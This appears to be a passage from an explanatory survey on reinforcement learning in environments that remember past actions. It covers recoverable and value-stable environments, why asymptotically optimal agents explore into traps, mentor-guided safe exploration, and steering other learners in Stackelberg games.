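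Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that "optimal" here refers to the single model with the lowest long-term loss if the agent keeps it in place. This definition excludes strategies that alternate between models. They also note that the problem is a Markov decision process in which the state is the current distribution and the action is the model to deploy. An agent that knew the transition rule could therefore plan a sequence of models.

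*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs months to build a credit history after a lender publishes a new model. Each applicant's data follow a Markov chain whose distribution approaches D(θ) only in the long run. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) instead considers a distribution map that itself changes over time. The best model then changes too, so the paper measures regret against a changing benchmark.

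Farina and Perdomo extended their result on stable mixtures to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployments. But the guarantee still relies on low hindsight regret, so it does not protect against traps.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

Limited memory is sufficient for learning but not necessary, because an environment may remember forever and still let the agent recover. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, looked for the most general conditions under which an agent can learn. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still bring the average reward arbitrarily close, again and again, to the long-run level an optimal policy would have reached from the start. The average need not stay near that level.

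The agent can exploit this if the true environment belongs to a countable list of recoverable ones. It works through the list, returning to each environment infinitely often. Each time, it acts as if that environment were the true one until its average gets close to the one expected there or the data rule that environment out. The agent's average therefore comes close to the optimum infinitely often, but it may fall far below the optimum in between.

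To keep the average near the optimum, the agent must be able to recover quickly from bad moves. Ryabko and Hutter compare two agents who both know the environment after step k, one that has made k possibly bad moves and one that has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first can catch up except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. The formal definition also requires average rewards to settle at a rate that doesn't depend on the past. For any countable list of value-stable environments, some policy achieves the optimal long-run average in all of them. Every Markov decision process with finitely many states is value-stable if some policy visits all of its states infinitely often.

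Two more monsters illustrate the difference between recoverable and value-stable games. Suppose a test above p = 1/4 makes the monster ready for the next 100 rounds. The agent loses at most about 6.25 in total reward per test, so it can keep testing at longer and longer intervals without lowering its long-run average. Now suppose the monster instead stays ready for as many rounds as the game has already lasted. This game is recoverable but not value-stable, because the agent can still recover from each test but loses more the later it tests, about 62.5 in round 1,000 and about 62,500 in round 1,000,000.

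Ryabko and Hutter show with another example that slow recovery can make learning impossible. Action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b gives 0, but in some environments its reward rises to 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times, for some unknown s, and then taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. To test this after a thousand uses of a, the agent has to take b more than a thousand times in a row. A failed test may only mean that s is larger, so the agent has to keep testing. If the reward for b never rises, each test lowers the average reward to 1/2 or less, while always taking a would average 1.

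For environments where the agent can't always recover from its mistakes, Ryabko and Hutter set a weaker goal. They define the worst-case optimal value as the average reward that the agent can still secure after any finite history. Under similar conditions, some policy achieves at least this value. In the game with the trap, this value is 0.5, which the agent could have earned from the first round by never fighting.

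### Exploring until something goes wrong

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied a weaker standard than low policy regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available from its current position. Like Poland and Hutter's standard, this one doesn't count past mistakes against the agent, so an agent caught in a trap can still meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

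Even this is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to an asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction.

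The proof has two steps. First, an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tried some course of action only finitely many times. Then there is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more try would have led to maximal reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. Second, if an opportunity for destruction keeps recurring, the agent takes it infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and this probability approaches zero with further attempts.

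Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't "incapacitated" in any ordinary sense. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would lose a great deal else if it lost all access to dangerous actions. The theorem applies only to agents that rule out no computable environment beforehand. An agent that already knows reliably what is dangerous can avoid those dangers.

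The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second gives 0 up to some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or always gives 0. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should try the second action at the start, because it estimates a 1 in 4 chance of getting the reward of 1 immediately. But if the agent tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, it estimates only a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever give a reward. One more try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider the decision reasonable.

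### Asking a mentor

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs or lets the mentor act. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

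Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, though, and Cohen and colleagues warn that it may still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

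Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set the stricter goal of making the total chance of a catastrophe approach zero. A low average risk isn't enough, because an agent with a 1% risk per round has almost no chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. They score the agent by the product of its chances of surviving each round instead of the sum of its rewards. The agent learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

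To decide when to ask, the agent relies on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the possible difference grows in proportion to the distance between the two. They proved that this isn't sufficient by itself, because in the worst case an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent's rate of asking and its extra risk over the mentor's both approach zero.

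The 2025 paper extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. In Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. The regret bound again depends on the number of dimensions. If a situation is described by n numbers, the bound after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10, ignoring constants, the agent needs about 10^22 steps before the bound on its average loss falls to 0.1.

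Plaut and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019), in which the agent can do better than a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result requires a finite number of states, and its regret bound grows in proportion to that number.

A mentor who demonstrates actions is less helpful if the environment responds to policies. Watching the mentor fight once doesn't show the agent how often it can safely fight. To apply these results to the game with the trap, the agent would have to treat each whole policy as one action and ask the mentor which to deploy. The mentor would also have to know that policies above 1/4 are dangerous, or at least behave as if it knew.

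### Environments that are themselves learning

An environment may also remember because it contains other learners. Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games*, studied a leader and a follower who both start out ignorant of their payoffs. The leader might be a recommender system, and the follower a user who is still discovering what they like. In one of their examples, the average rewards are as follows, with the leader's first:

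| | Follower chooses b₁ | Follower chooses b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses a₁ | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0 |
| Leader chooses a₂ | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.2 |

The follower does best with b₁ whichever action the leader picks, so the leader should choose a₁. Suppose both use the common method explore-then-commit, in which a learner tries every action equally often and then settles on the one with the best average. If the leader stops exploring first, it has seen the follower choose b₁ and b₂ equally often. It has then averaged about 0.4 per round from a₁ and 0.45 from a₂, so it commits to a₂. Once the follower settles on b₁, the leader earns 0.5 per round instead of 0.6, and the follower earns 0.3 instead of 0.4. Each loses 0.1 per round for the rest of the game, so regret is linear for both.

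The leader can prevent this by discarding the data it collects before the follower has nearly settled. Both players' regret is then of order T^(2/3), but only against a benchmark that allows for small mistakes by the other player. Donahue and colleagues proved that under the ordinary benchmark, in which the follower always gives the best reply, any pair of algorithms will leave at least one player with linear regret in some game. This is because the follower may be unable to distinguish two replies that are almost equally good for it, even though the leader earns 0.6 from one and 0.2 from the other.

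A no-regret learner that faces the same policy for long enough approaches a best reply, so an agent that knows the learner's payoffs can calculate which policy leads to the most favourable reply and stick to it. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) showed in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that an agent generally can't steer a learner whose payoffs it doesn't know. They constructed two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever algorithm the agent uses, there is some no-regret learner against which the agent's regret grows linearly with time in one of the games. This is possible because a learner can make some mistakes and still be no-regret, and those mistakes can keep the agent from finding out its payoffs.

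Steering becomes possible if the agent knows more about how the learner updates its behaviour. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the learner has only two actions and always adjusts its behaviour in a direction that raises its payoff. In another, it follows a standard gradient method with known step sizes. In both cases, the agent can estimate the learner's payoffs from its adjustments. The agent then commits to a policy that is good for itself, with a safety margin for estimation errors. If the share of rounds spent on estimation shrinks to zero, so does the agent's average loss.

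Others can steer the agent in the same way, since it is a learner too. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that algorithms with low hindsight regret, but no stronger guarantee, tend to be open to manipulation. Another player can earn more by varying its behaviour over time than by committing to any fixed policy. Algorithms with low swap regret don't have this weakness. An algorithm has low swap regret if it could not have done much better by replacing every use of one action with another, with the replacement chosen separately for each action. If an agent relies on low hindsight regret to reach a stable mixture, its environment may therefore learn from its behaviour how to exploit it.
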